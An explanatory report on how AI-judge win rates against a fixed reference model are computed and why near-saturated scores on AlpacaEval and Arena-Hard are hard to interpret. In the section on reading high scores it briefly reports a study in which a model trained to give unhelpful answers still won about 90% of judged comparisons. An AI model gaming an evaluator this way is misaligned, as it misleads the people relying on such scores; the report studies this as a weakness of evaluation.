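# What near-saturated win rates from AI judges show: ceiling effects, confounders and uncertainty

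## How is a win rate against a fixed reference produced?

Much of what people ask of a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) has no single correct answer. A computer cannot check a cover letter against an answer key, for example, so researchers often compare answers to such open-ended tasks instead of marking them. For each prompt in a set, they collect one answer from the model under evaluation and one from a reference model, which stays the same for every model evaluated. Papers also call the reference model the baseline or the anchor. A third model, the judge, then picks the better answer. The evaluated model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its answer.

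A win rate cannot rise above 100%, so once most models beat the reference on more than about 90% of prompts, the gaps between their win rates are small. Answer length, formatting, the judge's preferences or chance may explain those gaps, depending on how the win rates were produced.

### One comparison

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) includes a complete example from Arena-Hard, one of the two best-known benchmarks of this type. The prompt asks for a melody in the style of a folk tune, in a notation that uses ordinary letters. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, each write a tune. The judge receives the prompt and both tunes, labeled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". It is told to write its own answer first, compare the two answers with it, correct any mistakes, and consider whether the answers are helpful, relevant and concise.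 The judge writes a third tune, compares A and B over several paragraphs (A's melody has two distinct sections, B's only one), and concludes that A is slightly better.

A judge's verdict can depend on the order in which it sees the two answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested this by generating two similar GPT-3.5 answers to each question and showing each pair to several judges in both orders. All the judges had a strong position bias, and most favoured whichever answer came first. Swapping the order is the most common remedy, according to *Judging the Judges* (2026), but benchmarks implement it differently. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes a widespread rule under which the judge sees each pair in both orders and contradictory verdicts count as a tie. Arena-Hard also uses both orders but counts the two verdicts as separate games.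 AlpacaEval uses one randomly chosen order per prompt. Over hundreds of prompts, a random order helps the evaluated model about as often as it hurts it, though position may still affect any single verdict.

What remains is to average. Let v be 1 for a prompt on which the judge prefers the evaluated model, 0 for one on which it prefers the reference, and ½ for a tie. With N prompts,

win rate = 100% × (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N.

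Counting each tie as half a win, a model with 280 wins, 60 ties and 160 losses on 500 prompts scores (280 + 30) / 500, or 62%. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, point out two properties that make this number easy to interpret: swapping the model and the reference turns 62% into 38%, and a model compared with itself scores 50%. A score of 50% therefore always means that the model is as good as the reference in this judge's verdicts, but it doesn't show how good the reference is.

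### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

The 805 prompts of AlpacaEval come from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which introduced a cheap simulation of human feedback for research on training methods. Dubois, Li and colleagues merged five existing test sets, which supplied between 80 and 252 prompts each. They chose text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, as their reference because it was well studied and performed about as well as the models they were training. Their results therefore fell near the middle of the scale, and their best training method raised a small model's win rate from 44% to 55%.

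The first version of AlpacaEval kept this reference and used GPT-4 as the judge. Stronger models were soon added, and GPT-4 itself has a win rate of 95.3% on the leaderboard published with the software (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *AlpacaEval*). To make the test harder, the developers made GPT-4 Turbo both the reference and the judge in version 2, so one model supplies half of the answers and all of the verdicts. GPT-4 scored 23.6% with the new reference and judge.

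Version 2 also changed the form of the verdict. The judge now outputs a single token, the unit in which a language model produces text, and only two tokens are permitted, one for each answer. A model computes a probability for every candidate token before it emits one, and AlpacaEval 2 records those probabilities instead of the emitted token. If the judge gives a probability of 0.8 to the token for the evaluated model, v is 0.8 on that prompt. A close call therefore adds about half a win, whichever answer the judge slightly prefers. The formula stays the same, but the result is now an expected share of wins instead of a count.

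Li, Chiang and colleagues built Arena-Hard to better distinguish between strong models. They started with 200,000 prompts that members of the public had typed into Chatbot Arena (described below) and sorted them into about 4,000 topics. A language model scored each prompt on seven qualities, including specificity and the need for specialist knowledge. The researchers then drew two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics, which gave them 500 prompts, mostly technical problems. The reference is GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and the usual judge is GPT-4 Turbo. The judge compares each evaluated model with the reference twice per prompt, producing 1,000 verdicts per model.

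Each Arena-Hard verdict takes one of five values: A significantly better, A slightly better, tie, B slightly better, or B significantly better. In its post introducing the benchmark, Arena says that a big loss lowers a model's score more than a small one, which the team found effective for telling models apart. The score depends on how the five labels are converted into numbers, so percentages from different conversions are not comparable, even when the verdicts are the same. The leaderboard of Li, Chiang and colleagues gives the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 79.3%, while Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a database of GPT-4 verdicts against the same reference, gives it 0.666. The database scores each prompt from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125. Those steps would result from averaging two games in which a slight win is worth 0.75, a rule that would pull every score towards the middle.

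The second version of Arena-Hard has 750 prompts: 500 hard ones, largely software engineering, mathematics and logic puzzles, and 250 creative-writing tasks. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software package that runs several of these benchmarks, lists a separate reference for each part. It also lists two judges, one as the default in the code and one for the official leaderboard.

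| Benchmark | Prompts | Reference model | Judge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1 | 805 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Preferred answer; one random order |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Probability; one random order |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | Five levels; both orders |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 750 | o3-mini (hard prompts), Gemini 2.0 Flash (creative writing) | GPT-4.1 (default) or Gemini 2.5 (leaderboard) | Five levels; both orders |

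### Why one reference

An alternative to a fixed reference is to compare every model with every other, but for M models this takes M(M − 1)/2 matchups instead of roughly M. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) covers both designs, using 22 models and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. Comparing all pairs took 231 matchups and 173,250 comparisons for each judge, while a single reference needed about 16,500 comparisons.

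The saving from a fixed reference matters most to a developer who has just trained a new model. The developer runs one more matchup, which costs about $20 on Arena-Hard according to Li, Chiang and colleagues, and the other models' raw win rates don't change. In a full tournament, a 23rd model would need 22 new matchups.

Judges compare each model's answers with the reference's answers, never with another evaluated model's. If model A scores 75% and model B 60%, ranking A above B relies on an inference from those separate comparisons. The inference requires transitivity, which means that if A beats the reference and the reference beats B, then A should beat B. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges' verdicts violated transitivity, and they assume only that it holds "at least to some extent".

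### From percentages to strengths

Percentages are awkward for such inferences because a five-point gap near 50% does not represent the same difference in strength as a five-point gap near 95%. Analysts usually use log-odds instead. If p is the win rate as a fraction, the odds of winning are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm, ln(p/(1 − p)). A win rate of 50% has log-odds of 0. The log-odds scale has no upper limit, and equal steps on it multiply the odds by the same factor.

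The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, builds on this scale. It gives each system a single strength s and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)),

which is another way of writing that the log-odds of A beating B equal the difference of their strengths. Leaderboards often restate the strengths in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. Lushtaku and colleagues give the conversion: multiply by 400/ln 10, or about 174 points per unit of log-odds. A lead of 400 points then corresponds to odds of ten to one.

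With the reference's strength set at zero, model A from above wins 75% of its comparisons, so its odds are 3 to 1, its log-odds are 1.10 and its lead over the reference is 191 Elo points. Model B wins 60%, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1, log-odds of 0.41 and a lead of 70 points. The difference is about 0.69 in log-odds, or 120 Elo points, from which the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A would beat B about 67% of the time. Nobody has observed that match, so the prediction depends on the assumption that one number per model is enough. The same arithmetic shows why high win rates bunch together. A gain of 70 points lifts a model from 50% to 60%, but lifts a model already at 90% only to 93%.

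Arena-Hard fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the verdicts and then converts each language model's estimated strength back into a win rate against the reference. When every comparison involves the same reference, this returns the original win rate, because a plain maximum-likelihood fit sets each model's strength to the log-odds of its own win rate (including any extra weight for big wins and losses). The regression makes a difference when it includes further terms, such as answer length, or when the comparisons pair models in many combinations.

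### The human yardstick

Chatbot Arena pairs models in many combinations, and people judge the answers. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. The site opened in spring 2023 under LMSYS, a group that, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), grew out of a collaboration between several universities. The site was later renamed LMArena, and it has been called Arena since January 28, 2026. It had about 240,000 votes in January 2024, according to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), and now has more than 82 million, according to Arena (2026).

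The site first published Elo scores, which are updated after every game, as in chess. Chiang and colleagues replaced them with Bradley–Terry strengths, which are better suited to statistical estimation because Elo scores depend heavily on the order of the games. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that the platform, not the visitor, selects the two models, and Chiang and colleagues describe weighting that selection towards models of similar strength, where the outcome is least certain. A fixed-reference benchmark, by contrast, compares each model with the same reference on every prompt, even when the model is so much stronger that the result is predictable.

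Developers of automatic benchmarks generally test them by checking whether the judge ranks models in the same order as Arena's voters. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" because, although it was the largest public human evaluation available to them, its online voters may vote on surface features and miss, for instance, factual errors. Agreement with Arena is therefore somewhat stronger evidence that a judge predicts votes than that it recognises good answers.

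Length is the surface feature that researchers have studied most. They often call it a confounder. Strictly, a confounder is something that influences both a supposed cause and its effect, but in this literature, and in the rest of this report, the word covers any feature other than answer quality that moves the judge's preference. Length is more precisely a mediator, because the choice of model affects how long the answers are and length affects the verdict. Part of the model's effect on its win rate therefore comes through length, and some of that part may be deserved, since a longer answer can also be more useful.

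## What does a win rate of 95% still tell us?

GPT-4 clearly led the first AlpacaEval leaderboard in 2023. It beat text-davinci-003 on 95.3% of the 805 prompts, compared with 88.4% for Anthropic's Claude and 86.1% for ChatGPT. The leaderboard also lists a standard error for each score, which estimates how much the score would typically change with a different set of similar prompts. For GPT-4 it was 0.7 percentage points.

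That September, the Xwin-LM project released a 70-billion-parameter model and announced that it was the first to surpass GPT-4 on this benchmark. The model's download page, *Xwin LM 70B V0.1*, lists 95.57% for the new model and 95.28% for GPT-4. The difference is about two prompts out of 805, less than half of GPT-4's standard error, so another set of prompts could easily have reversed the order.

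### Arena-Hard fills up

LMSYS (2024) introduced Arena-Hard in April 2024 to separate models more clearly than MT-Bench, a leading chat benchmark of the time. Scores were at first well below 100%, with the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 79.3%. In December the Chinese company DeepSeek reported more than 86% for its V3 model, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes as the first open-source model to exceed 85%.

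By May 2025, scores above 90% were common. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which introduced Alibaba's Qwen3 family of models, includes the scores below. A Qwen3 model can either write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers ("thinking") or answer directly. The last two columns come from tests with an answer key. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition for American high-school students.

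| Model | Arena-Hard v0.1 | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.4 | 84.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, direct | 96.1 | 62.9 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 95.6 | 71.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 93.8 | 68.4 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, direct | 92.8 | 54.6 | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.3 | 71.5 | 79.8 |
| OpenAI o1 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking | 91.7 | 64.0 | 79.3 |

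The top three scores lie within 0.8 points, the equivalent of four prompts in 500. Two of them belong to Qwen3-235B, with and without thinking. Turning thinking off cuts its AIME score by more than half but raises its Arena-Hard score by half a point. Perhaps most Arena-Hard prompts don't need long reasoning, so answers with and without thinking are about equally good. Or the thinking answers may be better, but the reference model, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, is weak enough to lose to both. The judge could also be missing errors that an answer key would catch. We can't tell from the win rates alone which explanation is right.

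The second version of Arena-Hard uses stronger references, which lowered many scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, list results for 28 publicly available models with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On the hard prompts, where the reference is o3-mini, Qwen3-235B scores 48.6% and DeepSeek-R1 36.7%. But scores on the creative-writing part were already approaching the ceiling. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores 89.3% there and Gemini 2.5 scores 88.8%, with confidence intervals that largely overlap. After an adjustment for length and formatting, o3 rises to 92.4%, Gemini 2.5 falls to 85.2%, and DeepSeek-R1 moves into second place among these models with 89.2%.

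Such crowding is common. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks, including Arena-Hard, and found high or very high saturation in 29. The paper calls a benchmark saturated when nobody can reliably tell its top models apart and their scores approach the highest level seen so far. If the top models are indistinguishable but still well below a ceiling, it calls this stagnation. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than those with multiple-choice or similar formats, but benchmarks with more test items tended to be less saturated.

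Akhtar and colleagues' index of saturation is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and the fifth-best model divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap vanishes, and they class saturation as high from 0.7. For the five best models in the table above, counting each Qwen3 model once at its higher score, the formula gives 0.68. This figure depends heavily on how they count test items. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating their comparison, they use the square root of the number of items, so Arena-Hard's 500 prompts count as about 22. With all 500, Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over o1 is about 2.9 standard errors and the index is close to zero. (They designed these standard errors for accuracy-like scores and say that judge-based scores need their own.) So in spring 2025 Arena-Hard could probably still separate Gemini 2.5 Pro from o1, but it gave little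 evidence of whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than Qwen3-235B.

### Why gaps shrink near the top

When win rates are near 100%, a difference of two percentage points can mean a large difference in strength. Going from 95% to 97% takes about 92 Elo points, and going from 97% to 99% takes about 194. By comparison, going from 50% to 60% takes about 70.

The two versions of Arena-Hard provide a real example. On the first version, Qwen3-235B (thinking) scores 95.6% and the smaller Qwen3-30B scores 91.0%, a gap of 4.6 points. On the hard prompts of the second version, they score 48.6% and 30.5%, a gap of 18.1 points. Both gaps convert to about 133 Elo points. The exact match is a coincidence, since the prompts, the reference and the judge all changed, but the example shows how much a weak reference can compress a sizeable gap.

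If compression were the only problem, converting every score to Elo would solve it. But the conversion also magnifies chance. For n independent prompts that each end in a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate p is √(p(1 − p)/n). Near 95%, a small change in p changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

standard error of the log-odds = 1 / √(n p(1 − p)),

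and multiplying again by 174 expresses it in Elo points. The table applies this to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. Its last column gives the number of prompts that would make the strength estimate as precise as it is at 50%.

| Win rate | Standard error, percentage points | Standard error, Elo points | Prompts for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 12 | 805 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 20 | 2,200 |
| 95% | 0.8 | 28 | 4,200 |
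| 97% | 0.6 | 36 | 6,900 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 62 | 20,300 |

As the win rate rises above 50%, the error in the percentage shrinks while the error in estimated strength grows, so the two error columns make high scores easy to misread. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, GPT-4's win rate has a standard error of 0.7 points, compared with 1.6 points for Vicuna-13B, a small open model with a win rate of 70.4%. GPT-4's percentage is more precise, but its strength relative to the reference is estimated less precisely. Estimating strength as precisely at 95% as at 50% takes about 5.3 times as many prompts.

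This happens because the estimated strength of a model that almost always wins depends mainly on its few losses. In 805 comparisons, a 95% win rate means about 40 losses and a 99% win rate means about eight. If the judge decided four more comparisons against the 99% model, the model's win rate would fall by half a percentage point, but its estimated strength would fall by about 71 Elo points.

The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale, since p(1 − p) is as small at 5% as at 95%. Lushtaku and colleagues tested several small models on translated Arena-Hard v2.0 prompts. In Ukrainian, five of the models scored 2% or 3%, with overlapping intervals. In Chinese, the same five ranged from 10% to 22%, which makes them easier to tell apart.

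An Arena-Hard score isn't necessarily the percentage of prompts on which the judge preferred the model's answers. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) explains that a decisive verdict counts three times as much as a narrow one, and a tie counts as half a win. A model that wins 90% of its comparisons decisively and loses the other 10% narrowly therefore gets 2.7 units of wins for every 0.1 of losses and scores 96.4%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro in the table above.

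Graded verdicts can also leave the best models more room to raise their scores. The Stanford AIMS Lab database seems to give only partial credit for a slight win, so a model could win every comparison and still raise its average by winning more clearly. The best of the 72 models there, OpenAI's o1-mini, averages 0.79 out of 1.

### Which prompts make up the 95%?

All these conversions to Elo assume that one number describes how much stronger a model is than the reference, as if a model with a score of 95% had a 95% chance of winning on every prompt. But prompts differ, and a model can also score 95% when its chance of winning varies between them.

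Suppose a model always beats the reference on 90% of the prompts and has an even chance on the other 10%. Its expected win rate is 90 + 5, or 95%. If a new version wins 70% of the close comparisons and is otherwise unchanged, its win rate rises to 90 + 7, or 97%. The standard conversion turns this into a gain of 92 Elo points, as if the model had improved on every kind of prompt. On a set of 805 prompts, though, the whole gain is about 16 more wins among roughly 80 prompts, which might all be of one kind, such as requests for poems.

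A direct match between the two versions could also turn out differently from what their scores suggest. From 97% and 95%, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the new version beats the old one 63% of the time. But if the two are equally good on the 90% of prompts where both always beat the reference, and the new version wins 70% of the direct comparisons on the toss-ups, it wins only 52% overall (0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 70%). The two may not be equally good on that 90%. Both beat the reference on all of those prompts, so their scores can't show which one answers better there. In principle, the new version could win anywhere from 7% to 97% of the direct comparisons overall.

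A third possibility is that the model always wins on 95% of the prompts and always loses on the rest, perhaps because it can't do a certain kind of task. A single published percentage can't distinguish these cases, but repeating the evaluation with fresh answers to the same prompts would help. If the model had a 95% chance of winning on every prompt, the number of wins would typically vary by about six from one run to the next. If a tenth of the prompts were toss-ups and the model always won on the rest, the number would vary by between four and five. If every win and loss were fixed, it wouldn't vary at all.

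Some evidence suggests that prompts do differ in this way. Yorke took fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to the 500 hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0 and had GPT-4.1 judge them 17 times, under eight sets of instructions. Of the 496 prompts with complete verdicts, 131 had the same outcome (a win, a loss or a tie) all 17 times.

Outcomes changed most often on close calls. Yorke used one run with the default instructions to measure how strongly the judge preferred either answer, then compared two more runs with the same instructions. Those two runs differed on 43.4% of the prompts that the first run had scored as exactly tied, but on only about 5% of the prompts with the two largest margins.

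GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini are closely matched (GPT-4.1 mini scores about 53%), so these figures don't show how many prompts are settled when a model scores 95%. The share is presumably larger. Yorke also held the answers fixed, and new answers from the same models would add more variation. Still, the result fits a mixture of settled prompts and near toss-ups better than the same chance of winning on every prompt.

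### Three ways to read a high score

A win rate of 95% is good evidence that the judge prefers the model's answers to the reference's on most prompts of this kind. With 805 prompts, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 93% to 96%, so chance cannot explain the advantage. Whether the answers are also better depends on the judge. Liu and colleagues, researchers at Meta and Yale, reported in March 2026 that they had trained an 8-billion-parameter model that gave unhelpful answers and still won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons. That result does not show how often judges go wrong with ordinary models, which studies with human raters address.

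Even a win rate of 100% would mean only that a model always beats one particular opponent, so 95% doesn't show that the model is close to the limit of quality. Qwen3-235B scored about 96% against a GPT-4 from 2023 but about 49% against o3-mini, though on different prompts. On a test with an answer key, a score near 100% at least means that the model has solved nearly all of the problems, and Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation of a valid test can reflect real mastery.

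It is harder to tell whether a model with 95% is better than one with 93%. Xwin-LM also compared its models directly with GPT-4, and the results often differ from what the scores against text-davinci-003 suggest. The 70-billion-parameter model won 60.61% of its comparisons with GPT-4, although the two models' nearly identical scores imply about 52%. This result supports the project's announcement much better than the two-prompt lead did.

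Xwin's 13-billion-parameter model did better against GPT-4 than its score against text-davinci-003 would suggest. It scored 91.76% against text-davinci-003, while GPT-4 scored 95.28%. From these scores, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the Xwin model would win about 36% of direct comparisons with GPT-4, but it won 55.30%. ChatGPT scored higher against text-davinci-003 than the smallest Xwin model (89.37% to 87.35%), but won only 16.60% of its comparisons with GPT-4, while the Xwin model won 47.57%.

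These are a developer's figures for its own models, and a judge's preferences can skew a direct comparison just as they can an indirect one. One example on Xwin-LM's page asks how to say "good evening" in French. GPT-4 gives the word in one sentence, while the Xwin model adds when to use it, where it comes from and how to pronounce it. Either answer would probably beat a poor one from text-davinci-003, but a judge that favors longer answers may well choose the Xwin model's over GPT-4's. Ranking two models near the ceiling therefore also requires a reference against which their verdicts differ more often, a test of whether the gap exceeds chance, and some check on what the judge rewards.

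## Does the choice of reference change the ranking?

If each model had a single strength that determined the judge's verdicts, changing the reference would change the win rates but not the ranking. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by using each of their 22 models as the reference in turn. Five judges compared every pair of models on all 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, making 866,250 comparisons in total. Each judge produced 22 rankings, one per reference, plus an all-pairs ranking from a Bradley–Terry fit to all of its comparisons.

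The researchers compared each single-reference ranking with the same judge's all-pairs ranking and with Arena's human ranking as of September 2025. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

### The strongest model is the worst reference

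With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best reference was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-level model. Its ranking disagreed with the all-pairs ranking on 5 of 231 model pairs (τ = 0.957). The worst reference was o3, the strongest model in the pool, with 21 disagreements (τ = 0.818). Llama 4 Maverick, a weak model in this pool, did almost as badly (τ = 0.827). Agreement with the all-pairs ranking was generally highest when the reference was a mid-ranked model and fell towards both ends of the ranking.

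The table shows τ for the best of the 22 references and for o3, which was the worst reference for all five judges on both comparisons.

| Judge | All-pairs ranking: best reference | All-pairs ranking: o3 | Arena ranking: best reference | Arena ranking: o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.957 | 0.818 | 0.581 | 0.324 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.948 | 0.662 | 0.590 | 0.305 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.957 | 0.766 | 0.495 | 0.200 |
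| Qwen3-235B | 0.965 | 0.801 | 0.505 | 0.295 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.965 | 0.818 | 0.419 | 0.257 |

(These values come from the paper's results for individual references. Its summary of the five judges gives slightly different ones, such as 0.983 and 0.844 instead of 0.957 and 0.818 for DeepSeek-V3.)

A smaller test with AlpacaEval's prompts and 11 models produced similar results. Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B both reached 0.964 when used as references, compared with 0.782 for a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo and only 0.600 for the much weaker Falcon 40B.

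The all-pairs ranking comes from the same judge, so a high τ shows only that a single reference gives nearly the same ranking as a full tournament, not that the ranking is right. Against Arena's ranking, the full tournaments reached a τ of only 0.333 to 0.514, and some single references did better. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Qwen3-32B reached 0.581, compared with 0.495 for all pairs. References also placed differently in the two comparisons. Qwen3-235B came 20th of 22 in agreement with the all-pairs ranking but second in agreement with Arena. The evidence against using o3 as the reference is therefore solid, but the evidence that a middling reference best predicts human votes is much weaker.

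Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of reference matters about as much as the choice of judge. Their best and worst judges differ by 0.181 in agreement with Arena, and their best and worst references differ by 0.181 to 0.305, depending on the judge. But they tried 22 references and only five judges, and trying more options tends to widen the gap between best and worst. The comparison therefore shows that the reference deserves attention, but it doesn't establish that the reference matters more than the judge.

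The earlier *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also tried each of its 18 models as the reference, but found a different pattern. For most strong judges, agreement with Arena fell as the reference got stronger, but weak references caused no similar drop. Perhaps the weakest models weren't weak enough to cause one, since the study used models that ranked highly on Arena. Both studies are evidence against using the strongest model as the reference, but only the later one is evidence against using the weakest.

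### Why extreme references lose information

A prompt helps to rank two models only if they get different verdicts on it. Suppose models A, B and C each face the same reference on four prompts:

| Prompt | A | B | C | Pairs with different verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | win | win | win | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | win | win | loss | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | win | loss | loss | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | loss | loss | loss | 0 of 3 |

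Don-Yehiya and colleagues call the average of the last column the reference's informativeness. Here it is (0 + ⅔ + ⅔ + 0) / 4, or one third. A scores 75% and B 50%, but the whole difference comes from prompt 3.

If k of M models beat the reference on a prompt, the two models get different verdicts in k(M − k) of the M(M − 1)/2 possible pairs. This number is largest when half the models win, but even then it is only slightly more than half of the pairs in a large pool. It is zero when all the models win or all lose, which happens often when the reference is very weak or very strong.

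With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, informativeness was lowest with o3 as the reference, at about 45%, and highest with o3-mini, at 61%. Arena-Hard v2.0 uses o3-mini as its reference for hard prompts, which was a good choice for this pool. Informativeness can exceed 50% because the study counts all five verdict levels, so a narrow loss and a clear loss are different verdicts.

The model o3 beat every other model on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts. If only wins and losses counted, those 500 prompts would not distinguish between the other models, and the remaining 250 could raise o3's informativeness to at most about 17%. Its actual informativeness is 45%, so much of it must come from differences in how clearly the other models lost. The win rates behind the rankings ignore those differences, which helps explain why o3 did so badly as a reference. Across all 22 references, informativeness accounts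 for about 59% of the variation in agreement with the all-pairs ranking.

If two models near the ceiling both win 95% of their comparisons, each loses on 5% of the prompts. Their verdicts can therefore differ on at most 10% of the prompts, which is 50 of the 500 in Arena-Hard v0.1.

### How many prompts would be enough?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also calculated how large a benchmark must be to show that one model is better than another. They used a sign test, which drops every prompt on which the two models get the same verdict and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would. Suppose the better model really gets the better verdict on 55% of those informative prompts. To detect this with 80% probability, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, a one-sided test needs about

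n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 617

informative prompts. Here 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

Dividing by informativeness gives the total number of prompts needed, which is about 1,372 with o3 as the reference and about 1,012 with o3-mini. Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750. Larger differences take fewer prompts to detect. A 60–40 split requires 153 informative prompts, or 341 in total with o3 and 251 with o3-mini. These totals use the average informativeness across all pairs of models, so a particular pair may need more or fewer.

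A benchmark needs far more prompts when win rates are near the ceiling. If only wins and losses count, at most a tenth of the prompts are informative for two models with win rates around 95%, so getting 617 informative prompts would take at least 6,170 in total. If a tenth were informative, a 55–45 split would be a gap of only one percentage point, because one model would win alone on 5.5% of all prompts and the other on 4.5%.

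A test that also uses the margins of the verdicts needs fewer prompts. In a simulation with the study's own data, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives larger differences more weight, needed 930 prompts, compared with 1,143 for the sign test at average informativeness. Even 930 is more than the benchmark has. The Wilcoxon test also assumes that the judge's margins are meaningful. Gao and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because five-level verdicts in their experiments usually agreed less well with Arena's ranking than a plain choice between two answers did.

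Using more prompts doesn't make up for a bad reference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied the number of prompts with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. At around 600 prompts, single-reference rankings on average agreed with Arena as well as the all-pairs ranking did, but the ranking that used o3 as the reference stayed far below that level.

All five judges were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the results to carry over to the best commercial judges but did not test this. Whether a reference is "middling" also depends on the pool of models. Gemma 3 27B was a good reference for these 22 models, but in a pool of much stronger models it would lose to all of them. The researchers therefore advise choosing a reference close in ability to the models being compared and switching to a stronger one as they improve.

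### When preferences run in a circle

Even a well-placed reference can mislead if the judge's preferences are not transitive. Suppose a judge prefers A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is more complete, and C to A because C is clearer. With A as the reference, C wins and B loses, so C ranks above B, although the judge prefers B to C. Using B or C as the reference also reverses the judge's direct preference between the other two.

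The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in voting in 1785. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that they are very common when the alternatives are nearly equal.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for non-transitive verdicts in comparisons of 20 models on AlpacaEval. They first chose four triples of models, some far apart in strength and some close together, and measured the share of prompts on which the judge's three pairwise verdicts contradicted each other. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the share was 4.0% for the most widely spaced triple and 8.5% for the closest. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was between 21% and 23% for all four.

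Most of these contradictions came from ties, not from cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The researchers treated any preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, so a triple with two ties and a win also counted as a violation. Without the tie rule, the share of violations dropped below 3% for both judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rates were high mainly because it had a strong position bias, and averaging over both answer orders left many of its preferences close to 50%.

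The order of the answers also affected GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts. In the closest triple, its preferences were the same in both orders on 217 of 805 prompts, and only one of those prompts produced a contradiction, while the other 588 prompts produced 67. This suggests that most contradictions come from unstable verdicts and few from cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). But asking the judge to write out its reasoning first, as Arena-Hard does, raised the number of contradictions from 68 to 153, even though it made the verdicts less dependent on order.

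Newer judges also have this problem. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. It used different answers and counted violations differently, so these rates can't be compared with those for GPT-4 Turbo.

Most contradictions cancel out when averaged over hundreds of prompts. Xu and colleagues found no cycles between whole models when they compared all 20 in both orders. With one random order per comparison, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Milder inconsistencies remained even with both orders. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 50%, so they should have had the same win rate against Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons and GPT-4 Turbo won 72%.

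Differences of that size can reorder close competitors. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the reference and found that only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. On average, 61% of the models kept their rank between any two of the rankings. These figures make the rankings look less stable than they are, because two nearly equal models that trade places count as two changed ranks.

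### Changing the reference, or doing without one

Several designs can reduce the dependence on one reference. The main difference in the effort they require is the number of matchups, each of which compares two models on the full set of prompts.

| Design | Matchups to rank 22 models | Matchups to add one more |
|---|---|---|
| One outside reference | 22 | 1 |
| Three outside references | 66 | 3 |
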